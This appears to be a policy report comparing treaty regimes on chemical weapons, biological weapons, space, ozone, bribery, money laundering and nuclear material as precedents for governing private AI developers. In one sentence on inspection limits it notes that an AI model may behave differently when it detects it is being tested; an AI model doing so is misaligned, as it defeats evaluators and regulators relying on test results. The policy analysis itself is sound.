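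The factory probably has a recipe it wants to keep from competitors. If the inspectors ask to see areas beyond the declared plant, the convention provides for managed access, which lets a site protect its secrets while the inspectors get the answers they need. Staff can cover equipment, put papers away, log off computers and ask for a test that shows only whether a particular chemical is present. A government that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. Escorts also help protect a plant's confidential information, which India's National Authority lists among their tasks.

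The inspectors have 96 hours on site and up to another 24 to write their report. The government and the OPCW then normally agree on detailed rules for later visits. The convention allows no more than two routine inspections of a Schedule 2 site in a year, and British sites of this kind have had one every three to four years on average.

All of this assumes that the company declared its factory. For undeclared plants, the convention provides for challenge inspections, in which any party can ask the OPCW to search any site in another party's territory. The inspected country gets only 12 hours' notice. But no party has ever requested one, according to the British guide. A company that declares nothing therefore faces more risk from its own government than from the OPCW.

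### How much of the system works

In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, covering 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 other chemical plants. It planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In March, however, its director-general warned that rising costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

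Money has since become the larger problem. In November the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told governments that the organisation was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reports that unpaid American dues largely caused the shortfall. According to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*, Dallafior planned to freeze some work in December and said that planned operations would have to stop on 1 January unless the arrears arrived very soon. The same week, the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* welcomed the "return to 241" inspections in the revised 2027 budget, a number the inspectors will reach only if governments pay for it.

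Legislation has also been slow. The OPCW checks whether each party has a basic set of legal measures, including definitions, controls on chemicals, penalties and rules for citizens abroad. By 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties (67%) had laws covering the whole set, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 36 had laws covering part of it, and 27 had either passed none or reported none. The figures rely on governments' own reports, and only nine of those 27 answered the latest request for information.

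In 2021, 118 countries had full legislation (OPCW 2021). Adding twelve more in four years is steady progress, but at that rate the remaining 63 would need another 21 years. Most of the countries without full laws probably have little chemical industry, so the gap matters less for inspections than for prosecuting a person who makes a weapon in a rented workshop.

By contrast, 192 parties have set up a national authority. A minister can often name an office without parliament, whereas a criminal law must be drafted and taken through the legislature. An AI treaty would probably follow the same pattern, with most governments naming a contact point quickly but many taking decades to give it powers. Even capable governments miss deadlines. Three countries filed their 2026 plans for Schedule 1 facilities late, according to OPCW (2026).

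### The US implementing act

The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, and the United States ratified it just before it entered into force. Congress did not pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* until October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued detailed rules for industry only at the end of 1999. Inspections of American commercial plants began in May 2000. The convention required initial declarations within 30 days of entry into force, so the United States was in breach for about three years, while inspectors were already visiting plants in Europe and Japan.

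The act makes it a federal crime for anyone to make, possess or use a chemical weapon. A court can impose a prison sentence of any length, and life imprisonment or death if someone dies. Ordinary companies are far more likely to deal with the act's paperwork rules, which require them to keep records and file declarations with the Commerce Department. The department's rules appear in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. Even a plant that makes only unlisted organic chemicals must file a declaration if it makes enough of them, because officials want to know which plants could produce a weapon or its ingredients.

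As passed, the act set civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each record-keeping violation and $25,000 for unlawfully obstructing an inspection, with every day counting as a new violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised these amounts, but they are still much smaller than the $1 million fines in the AI laws of California and New York. However, a manager who knowingly breaks the chemical rules can also go to prison for up to a year, while those two AI laws provide only for civil penalties.

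#### Consent, warrants and trade secrets

International inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter an American factory. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if an owner refused to let them in. Congress applied the same principle to OPCW inspections. The government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must get an administrative warrant from a judge by showing that the plant falls within the inspection rules and that they chose it properly. They do not have to show suspicion of a crime. For a challenge inspection without consent, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

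Congress also worried about industrial espionage. The act exempts confidential business information that companies submit from freedom of information requests, and officials who wilfully leak it can face up to five years in prison. Companies can bring claims against the US government if an inspection causes them to lose property, including trade secrets. Congress also barred staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors, so that a chemical weapons inspection would not lead to a pollution fine.

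Some of the limits do more than protect companies. The president can refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives a party no general right to refuse. Such a refusal would be legal under US law but would breach the convention. Congress also prohibited officials from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States, so the OPCW cannot use its network of foreign laboratories to check a disputed American result. If other parties copied both limits, inspectors would have much less power to settle a serious dispute.

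An American law that made developers "admit outside evaluators" would need a similar procedure for developers that refused. It could provide for administrative warrants, which would not require accusing anyone of a crime. Legislators would also have to keep any presidential veto narrow enough for foreign governments to trust the results, or accept that other countries might use the same veto against American evaluators.

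#### Bond v. United States

The most famous case under the act arose from a personal dispute, not from industry. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another chemical online, and over several months spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed the powder, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

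Bond argued that Congress had no power to punish a local assault just because a treaty dealt with chemical weapons. *Missouri v. Holland*, the 1920 decision that lets Congress carry out valid treaties even on subjects usually left to the states, weighed against her argument. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) all nine justices ruled for her, but six of them did not decide the constitutional question because they found that the act did not cover what she did. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to turn ordinary local crimes into federal ones, and that it had not done so.

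Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought the act plainly did cover Bond and would have held it unconstitutional as applied to her. They were only three of the nine justices, so *Missouri v. Holland* survived. The decision also left the rules for chemical plants alone, and a reporting duty for AI developers looks safe from a similar challenge because selling a model across the country is not a local matter. Drafters should still say clearly whom an AI law covers, since a court may narrow a vague one that could apply to a student with a laptop.

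### Why the chemical industry helped

Many chemical companies helped to write the convention. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators for more than a decade. In 1989 industry representatives from many countries met governments in Canberra and promised to support a ban. Companies let officials hold trial inspections at working plants, which showed negotiators what inspectors did and did not need to see. This work did much to shape the convention's protections for confidential information. In Britain, too, the convention came into force after "intensive consultations" with the industry, according to the government's guide.

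The companies had good reasons to support the convention. Disasters such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India had badly damaged the industry's reputation, and reputable firms did not want to be associated with nerve gas. Since 2000, the convention has also barred parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. During the Senate debate, the American association warned that staying out could put up to $600 million of exports a year at risk. By 1997 its members were lobbying for ratification against conservative senators who said they were defending business.

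The convention also required companies to give up very little. Commercial manufacturers were not selling chemical weapons, so the ban did not reduce their sales, and the inspections were a tolerable nuisance. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that compliance is high where a treaty requires little change. AI developers would find it much harder to accept a treaty that delayed or restricted their models, because those models are their main product. A duty to report incidents and admit evaluators is closer to what the chemical industry accepted, and some developers already say they want such a duty.

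### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 without any inspectors. Article IV (reproduced by the University of Oregon) requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of biological weapons on its territory. As written, this duty is as demanding as Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no international body checks whether governments have fulfilled it or whether their companies obey.

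From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to fill this gap in the Biological Weapons Convention. The final draft would have required declarations from certain laboratories and vaccine plants, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not fix it. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheats but would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the effort collapsed.

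The American drug industry did little to save the protocol. Drug companies did not tell senators that they wanted it, although chemical companies had done so for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits and wanted investigations only where there was evidence of a violation. Drug companies had less to gain than chemical companies, because the protocol offered no comparable advantage in trade. They also had more to lose, because an inspector who took a few cells of a valuable production strain could in principle give a competitor the means to grow the whole product. The US government had its own reasons to keep visitors out of biodefence laboratories, and might well have rejected the protocol even if the industry had supported it.

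Governments are still trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. GCSP's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* covers a working group's efforts to do so, from early 2023 to its draft recommendations in 2026. Article VII deals with help for countries under biological attack, so private laboratories would not face inspections as a result of agreement on it.

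AI resembles biology more than chemistry in how little a thief needs to take. Someone who copies a model's weights has the entire model, just as someone who takes a living cell can grow more of it. Twelve tonnes of thiodiglycol would be much harder to steal. AI developers are therefore likely to share the drug companies' fears about inspectors, and a treaty that ignored those fears could fail for the same reason.

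### What carries over to AI

Several writers on AI treaties have looked to the chemical regime as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares AI infrastructure to precursor chemicals and the plants that handle them, which have legitimate uses but can also serve catastrophic ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also compares computing power to precursors and treats the OPCW's inspections as a precedent, but cautions that such analogies all have significant limits.

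The two-level threshold would also work well for AI. The EU's and California's thresholds for computing power happen to be ten times apart, like the ones for declaring and inspecting Schedule 2 chemicals. A treaty could require developers to declare training runs above the lower figure and admit inspectors above the higher one. Governments would then know which companies were approaching the frontier before they had to inspect them.

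Advance declarations would also help. A chemical company has to declare what it plans to make next year, while the sample duty requires a developer to report only after something has gone wrong. A national authority would give developers and foreign governments a single office to contact. The planned warning channel between the United States and China needs such an office in both capitals.

Managed access may be the most useful part of the Convention to copy for AI. An evaluator often needs to test an unreleased model without taking its weights, much as an OPCW inspector needs to know whether a chemical is present without learning the recipe. The technical methods differ, but negotiators can copy the rule that a company may withhold a secret only if its government makes a real effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

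An AI inspectorate would also have a smaller job than the OPCW, which covers chemical plants all over the world, because at most a few dozen companies train models near the frontier. With the OPCW's budget of $91 million, it would probably cost less per year than a leading developer spends on training a single model.

The analogy with AI is weakest when it comes to the substance being regulated. Thiodiglycol is the same molecule everywhere, and a chemist can test for it in an afternoon. No comparable test can show that an AI model is safe. Inspectors can't easily tell from the finished weights how much computing power the developer used, and a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it.

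Chemical plants have known locations, but this sets them apart from AI less than it first appears, because the largest data centres are bigger than most chemical factories and use so much power that they are hard to hide. However, a developer can rent computers in several countries, and the company that owns a data centre may not know what its customers are training there. Once a model is finished, someone can run copies of it in places that inspectors don't know about.

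Keeping up with technology is probably the hardest problem. The parties added no chemicals to the schedules for more than twenty years, until 2019, after Russian agents had used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. The change took effect in 2020. A similar list for AI might last only two years. The chemical treaty is also starting to fall behind. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) warned that scientific progress now allows people to develop and produce toxic chemicals without any verification. Britain wants substantial reform of the inspection system at the next review in 2028.

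An AI treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's broad ban, which covers even poisons nobody has listed yet, and leave the technical thresholds to a body that can change them within months. It would also need more frequent inspections. A Schedule 2 site in Britain goes three or four years between inspections, and in that time an AI developer would have replaced the model inspectors saw on their last visit.

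## International rules on space companies, ozone, bribery and money laundering

The Chemical Weapons Convention sends international inspectors into private factories, which few other regimes do. The rules on space, ozone, foreign bribery and money laundering leave inspection to national governments, and the money laundering rules are not a treaty, but all four have still changed what companies have to do.

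### Space: governments that answer for companies

Article VI of the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty* reverses the usual rule that a state does not answer for private companies. Parties bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a company carries them out, and a company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The clause was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted companies to be able to operate there. They agreed to allow companies as long as a government was answerable for each one.

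The 1972 Liability Convention gave governments a financial reason to regulate space companies. If a satellite falls on someone's house, the state that launched it must pay, even if nobody was at fault. *National Laws Governing Commercial Space Activities* (Dempsey, 2016) lists protecting the treasury among states' reasons for passing space laws, along with meeting treaty obligations, keeping the public safe and promoting the industry.

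Britain's *Outer Space Act 1986* imposes duties on companies to secure "compliance with the international obligations of the United Kingdom", the purpose stated in its long title. A minister may license an activity only if it is consistent with those obligations, and a company that operates without a required licence commits an offence. Companies must also reimburse the government, up to a limit, for claims arising from their activities.

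The United States enforced its equivalent rules against an American start-up, Swarm Technologies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites that use radio, refused Swarm permission to launch four satellites smaller than a paperback because it doubted that anyone could track them. Swarm launched them from India anyway in January 2018, and later agreed to pay $900,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018). The FCC had authority over the company regardless of where it launched.

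Other penalties have been smaller. *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*, an FCC presentation to the UN, describes a $150,000 settlement with the broadcaster DISH, which had left an old satellite 122 km above its working orbit instead of the promised 300 km. DISH's revenue in 2022 was more than $16 billion, so the penalty equalled about five minutes of revenue. Licences give the FCC more leverage than fines do, because a satellite company cannot do business without permission to use radio.

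The treaty does not fully explain this, because the FCC's power over radio dates from 1934. But von der Dunk (2019), in *Scoping National Space Law*, writes that lawyers have always seen Article VI as the main international obligation behind national laws on private space activity. The *Schematic Overview of National Regulatory Frameworks for Space Activities* (2025), compiled for COPUOS, the UN's space committee, covers 49 countries. Some of them have only a space agency or an advisory committee, so fewer than 49 license companies. The treaty has been ratified by 116 states, according to the Orange County Bar Association's *Space Law 101* (2025). Many of the rest presumably have no space companies to license.

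Article VI's main weakness is that it does not define "national activities" or say what supervision must involve, and no international body checks compliance. The United States accounted for 217 of the world's 329 commercial launches in 2025, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026). It licenses launches, re-entry, radio use and imaging of the Earth, but Congress has never decided which agency should authorise newer activities such as private space stations, refuelling in orbit and the removal of debris. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) describes a decade of failed attempts to settle this, in which two departments competed for the job. The Commerce Department began a pilot certification scheme in August 2026, but it is voluntary and a certificate has no direct legal effect, according to Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce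 Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026). Malysheva (2026) argues that scattered national rules are undermining legal certainty and suggests adding a protocol to the treaty.

### Ozone: a national cap shared out among companies

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, capped each party's production and consumption of CFCs and lowered the caps in steps. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its cap by closing its factories and buying from abroad. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries risked losing their foreign suppliers and customers.

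To stay under a national cap on ozone-depleting chemicals, a government has to get particular companies to make less. Under Title VI of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this by giving allowances to companies that had made or imported the chemicals in earlier years, and reducing those allowances over time. A company uses up its allowances as it produces or imports, and can trade them with other companies, according to EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*.

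Under the schedule in the 1990 law, a company that made 10,000 tonnes of a CFC in the baseline year could make 80% of that, or 8,000 tonnes, in 1992. To make 9,000, it had to buy allowances for the other 1,000 from a company that would then make 1,000 tonnes less, so the national total stayed the same. The EPA's rules counted every kilogram over the limit as a separate violation, so the penalties for large-scale cheating could be ruinous.

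The parties can vote to speed up the cuts for chemicals the protocol already covers, and the new schedule binds every party without another ratification. Congress allowed for this in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2015), which defines the protocol to include such adjustments. The United States moved its deadline for ending CFC production from 2000 to the end of 1995. To keep companies from avoiding the limits by producing elsewhere, the U.S. Code also directs the president to prohibit anyone from investing in plants to make these chemicals in countries outside the protocol. The EPA later used allowances again for HCFCs, a less damaging group of replacements, to meet the treaty's 75% cut in 2010.

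DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years. It cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a replacement. In 1986 it announced its support for international limits. In 1988, after scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated regions, it promised to stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell replacements.

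DuPont may have backed the treaty partly to get rid of CFCs, a cheap product that its rivals also sold. But the substitutes were not ready in 1987, and the companies knew only roughly what they would be and that they would cost several times as much. The treaty's cap on CFCs gave customers a reason to pay that price. Because the cap applied in most producing countries, DuPont could switch without fearing that a foreign rival would undercut it with CFCs.

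The Montreal Protocol has had the best results of the four regimes. Governments have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it controls, and UN-backed scientists projected in 2023 that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The protocol's weakness is checking compliance, because it has no inspectors and relies on figures that governments report. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, started rising again around 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Scientists discovered the rise by sampling the air and published their findings in 2018. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make insulating foam. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

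### Bribery: liability in any legal form, and reviews that no country can veto

The United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977. American exporters complained that their European rivals could still pay bribes and, in some countries, claim them as tax deductions. The US government spent much of the next two decades trying to get other governments to adopt the same rule. The result was the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which entered into force in 1999.

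The convention requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime and to make companies liable for it "in accordance with its legal principles". This wording leaves room for legal systems in which companies cannot be convicted of crimes. Germany, for example, fines companies through administrative proceedings, which the convention accepts as long as the penalties are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. A treaty containing the sample duty could allow the same flexibility and avoid an argument over legal theory unrelated to AI.

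Peer review puts pressure on governments. Experts from two other parties read a country's laws, visit it, and question prosecutors, companies and campaigners. All the parties then discuss the report in the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, which publishes it and later checks what the country has done. The country can comment on the findings but cannot veto them, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). If a country lags badly, the group can warn others to take extra care with its companies, which is one of the additional measures covered in the OECD's *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery*.

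Britain took more than a decade to implement the convention properly. It ratified the convention in 1998, relying on corruption statutes from 1889, 1906 and 1916. Reviewers soon found these inadequate, and in 2001 Parliament extended them to foreign officials. Prosecutors still had to prove that someone at the very top of a company was involved, which is hard when the company is large. The government published a new bill in 2003, but it was heavily criticised and did not become law. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped its investigation of BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and the government cited national security. The working group sent a special mission to London and in 2008 warned that British companies might face extra checks from their business partners.

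Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, and it took effect in July 2011. Under section 7, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors no longer have to find a guilty director. The section also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in Britain. The anti-corruption group Transparency International credits the Act to the working group's reviews and to campaigners. The BAE scandal surely helped too, though it is hard to say how much each contributed.

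By the end of 2024, the parties had criminally sanctioned at least 315 companies and 752 individuals for foreign bribery and imposed another 201 administrative and civil sanctions, according to the OECD. But 16 of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind. New criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year up to 2021 to about 22 a year after that. Ukraine joined next, in December 2026 (Mukhina 2026, *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*).

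Some of the countries that lag behind are rich and have capable courts. Belga News Agency's *OECD* reports that Belgium had convicted five individuals and no companies since 2013. Italy had fully carried out 18 of the working group's recommendations and not carried out 23, according to the National Law Review's *Italy’s Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report* (2025). Governments are easily tempted to leave these cases alone because prosecuting them harms a national exporter and benefits its competitors abroad.

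Enforcement has wavered even in the United States, where the rules against foreign bribery began. In February 2025 President Trump paused most enforcement of the American law for 180 days and asked for guidelines that put American competitiveness first. The Justice Department effectively ended the pause in June. In the second half of the year it reached agreements with two companies and indicted a third, according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). A later edition reported that by the summer of 2026 the department was still bringing cases but was also trying to drop some prominent older ones.

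When a company's own government does little about bribery, foreign prosecutors partly make up for it. anticor.world (2026) summarises an OECD study of 31 cases, from Siemens in 2008 to March 2026, in which countries took coordinated action against a company. Belga reported that many Belgian businesses act against bribery only when foreign regulators press them.

### Money laundering: a list that banks act on

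The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, is not based on a treaty. It publishes standards for what national law should require of banks, such as checking who their customers are, keeping records and reporting suspicious payments. Assessors evaluate each country's laws and, increasingly, whether they work in practice. FATF puts a country with serious gaps on its "grey list" if the country agrees to a plan to fix them, and on its "black list" if it does not cooperate. The black list contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar when AGBI (2024) described it.

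The FATF imposes no official sanctions on grey-listed countries, but listing has pushed governments into successful reforms, according to the U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023). Most of the pressure comes from foreign banks. A London bank that handles payments for a bank in a listed country worries about its own regulator, so it asks for more documents, charges more or ends the relationship. Importers and local banks then complain to their finance minister. Once the law changes, the local bank obeys because its own supervisor can fine it or take away its licence.

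After a poor evaluation in 2021, South Africa's parliament amended five statutes in a single act, which the president signed in December 2022. The FATF still put the country on its grey list two months later. South Africa then completed a 22-item plan and left the list in October 2025.

Economists disagree about how much listing costs a country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, found a large fall in capital inflows. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* puts that fall at 7.6% of GDP on average, and cites an analysis of payment messages between banks that found listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments. But several older studies found little or no effect. The effect of listing is hard to isolate because the FATF lists countries for their weak controls, which may put investors off even without a list. Banks may also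 start to reduce their business with a country during the evaluation, before the FATF announces anything.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to isolate the effect of the listing itself. They compared flows around the listing date with an estimate of what flows would have been without it, and separately looked for a sudden change on the publication date. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For an economy the size of South Africa's, with a GDP of about $400 billion a year, that would be $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a quarter. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in those more open to trade and foreign capital.

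This estimate seems more believable than the 7.6%, partly because it is smaller and partly because its method deals better with what banks do in advance. The two figures also measure somewhat different things, since Lagarda and Verastegui deliberately left out anything banks did before publication.

None of these studies shows that money laundering has fallen. Lagarda and Verastegui say that theirs does not, and they cite work arguing that listing can trap poor countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A government can pass every law on the FATF's plan without convicting anyone. The list also has little force against the countries at the centre of world finance, since foreign banks would probably not treat New York as they treated Johannesburg. In 2016 the FATF criticised the United States for not knowing who really owned its companies. Congress passed a law to fix this, but in March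 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it.

### What moved the states and what moved the firms

| Rules | Why states legislated | Why firms comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | They answer for their companies and may have to pay for damage | They need a licence to launch and to use radio | Vague duty that nobody checks |
| Montreal Protocol | Binding caps, and lost trade for countries outside | They need allowances, and could sell substitutes | Relies on governments' own figures |
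| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention | American pressure and public reviews | Fear of prosecution at home or abroad | Governments are reluctant to prosecute their own exporters |
| FATF standards | Listing makes foreign banking harder | Bank supervisors can fine them or withdraw licences | Laws may exist only on paper, and large financial centres have little to fear |

Satellite operators, CFC producers and banks all need permission before they can do business. The bribery rules include no such requirement, so they depend on prosecutors finding out about bribes afterwards and choosing to act. This probably explains much of the unevenness in the bribery figures. AI developers in the United States are closer to companies under the bribery rules, since they need no licence to train or release a model.

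States acted fastest when staying out would soon harm them. The Montreal Protocol created this pressure through trade, and the FATF did so through banks. The equivalent for AI would be to restrict access to advanced chips and large data centres, which a handful of countries control. This idea resembles proposals to certify whole jurisdictions for AI, and it would need American support. American governments pushed for the ozone, bribery and money laundering rules, but the present one opposes international control of AI. No other country can easily take its place, because the leading chip designers are American.

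Other conditions look more favorable for AI. There are few frontier developers, just as there were few major CFC producers. A company that expects to take precautions anyway also has good reason, as DuPont did, to want its rivals to take them too.

But DuPont had another chemical to sell, while a developer told to delay its best model can offer only an older one that customers already have. In theory, a regulator could cap computing power and divide it among developers, as the EPA did with CFC allowances. However, a kilogram of CFC does the same damage every year, while developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. The sample duty avoids these problems because it doesn't remove any product from the market.

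Peer review would be the easiest part to copy. The OECD already publishes developers' answers to its questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, but nobody reviews how well governments oversee those developers. Experts from other countries could ask whether a government has an incident-reporting law, how many reports it has received and what it did about them. They could start with the governments that signed the Paris Call. The reviews would take few resources to start, but Britain's example suggests that it might take ten years to shame a reluctant government into acting, which is a long time given how fast AI changes.

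### Whether the cases were picked because they worked

Lessons drawn only from regimes that people remember for their success can be misleading, because other attempts at international rules have failed or won little support. The UN began negotiating a code of conduct for multinational companies in the 1970s and gave up in 1992. Talks on a treaty about business and human rights have gone on since 2014 without producing one. Fewer than 20 states have joined the 1979 Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Someone who studied only these cases would conclude that international rules hardly ever reach companies.

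The objection is right that these four regimes provide almost no evidence of how likely an AI treaty is to work. They were chosen with hindsight, so it would be a mistake to count them as four successes out of four.

Selection bias is less of a problem for claims about how such rules work, because some of the evidence comes from comparisons within a single regime. All 46 parties to the bribery convention had accepted the same text, but only 30 had punished anyone. The United States licenses rockets but not private space stations, though Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty applies to both. Lagarda and Verastegui compared flows in the same countries before and after listing. Nobody chose these comparisons for their good results, and several of the results were poor.

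The failures also fit the pattern fairly well. Under the Moon Agreement, countries were to share the benefits of mining the Moon. This offered space companies nothing, and a state lost nothing by staying out. The drug industry similarly had little to gain from the protocol on biological weapons. Still, any success will differ from any failure in some way, and there are too few cases to be sure that the difference identified here is the one that mattered.

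Even among the successes, the time taken to bind companies varied widely. The EPA issued its first limits on CFC producers 11 months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Britain signed the bribery convention in December 1997, but a law that let prosecutors readily convict a large company did not come into force until July 2011.

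## Is privately built AI harder to govern than state weapons?

People who doubt that treaties can control AI often point out that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas companies own the leading AI models. A government that agrees to scrap missiles can order its own officers to do it, but one that agrees to limit AI has to pass a law and then make companies obey it. Around the end of 2023, Eoin McNamara of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs wrote that governments keep nuclear weapons under strict control, but that the US government has less control over the private enterprises that drive AI.

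The claim that privately built AI is harder to govern than state weapons combines three separate questions: whether a state can bind its companies, whether it wants to, and whether other states can check that it has. The claim is mostly wrong on the first, because a state with working courts can bind a company more easily than anyone can bind a state. It seems right on the second, because so much money and military power now depend on AI that states may be reluctant to restrict it. On the third, warheads are much easier to count than models are to assess, but governments have opened private sites to foreign inspectors more readily than military ones.

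### The American nuclear monopoly

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) a US government monopoly. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to own all such material in the country and every plant that could produce it, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone who already owned some lost title to it and received compensation. Researchers and hospitals could get the material from the commission, but never enough for a weapon, and the commission had to take it back from anyone who ignored its safety standards.

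In section 11 of the same law, Public Law No. 585, Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, again with compensation.

Private companies stayed involved as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Contractors had to report to the commission, accept frequent inspections and get permission before subcontracting any production. The president decided at least once a year how much material to make. The government relied on private expertise from the beginning, but it owned the plants and everything they produced.

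This made later arms control treaties simpler, because each side was making promises about weapons it owned and commanded. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host country could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative credits a series of such treaties with helping to cut the world's stockpile from 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

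But a state that owns its weapons can stop cooperating whenever it likes. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, and Russia stopped exchanging data. The United States declared Russia non-compliant and withheld its own data in return, but it had no court or police force to turn to. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left no treaty limit on the two countries' strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

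The Soviet Union had done worse with biological weapons. In 1975 it joined the convention banning them, and then it secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for more than a decade. A comparison of AI with state weapons should include that case as well as the missiles.

### Private reactors under licence

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened the nuclear industry, until then a government monopoly, to private companies. They could own and run reactors if they had a licence, but the government kept title to the fuel. A commercial licence lasted up to 40 years. The company had to meet safety standards and give the Atomic Energy Commission technical information, and it could not be under foreign control. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the commission could suspend licences, take back the fuel or order a reactor to operate, with compensation for any damage.

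Two short sections of the 1954 act dealt with future international agreements. Under section 121, any part of the act that conflicted with a later treaty, or with a later agreement that Congress had approved, would have no effect while the conflict lasted. Section 122 required the commission to give "maximum effect" to the policies in such agreements. Congress had thus done much of the legislative work needed to implement a treaty in advance. When a treaty came, a regulator with power over every reactor owner would already exist, and it could pass on many new duties by changing its rules.

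In 1964, eighteen years after the monopoly began, Congress let companies own the fuel as well, having concluded that the government could control the material without owning it. In his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), President Lyndon Johnson called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry", but promised that the government would keep the control it needed. Congress amended the act's statement of purpose to cover nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". One aim was to ensure that the government could make and enforce agreements with other nations. That wording is still in force in *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that covers atomic energy.

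International inspections came to private plants in much the same way. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States had no such obligation, but President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian plants too, so that other countries could not complain that inspections burdened only their industries.

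eCFR's *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (2026) sets out the resulting rules for companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors, notifies a company in writing that its plant comes under the agreement with the IAEA. The company must then report its stocks of nuclear material and any changes to them, and admit IAEA inspectors once the commission has confirmed their credentials. A commission employee accompanies the inspectors throughout the visit.

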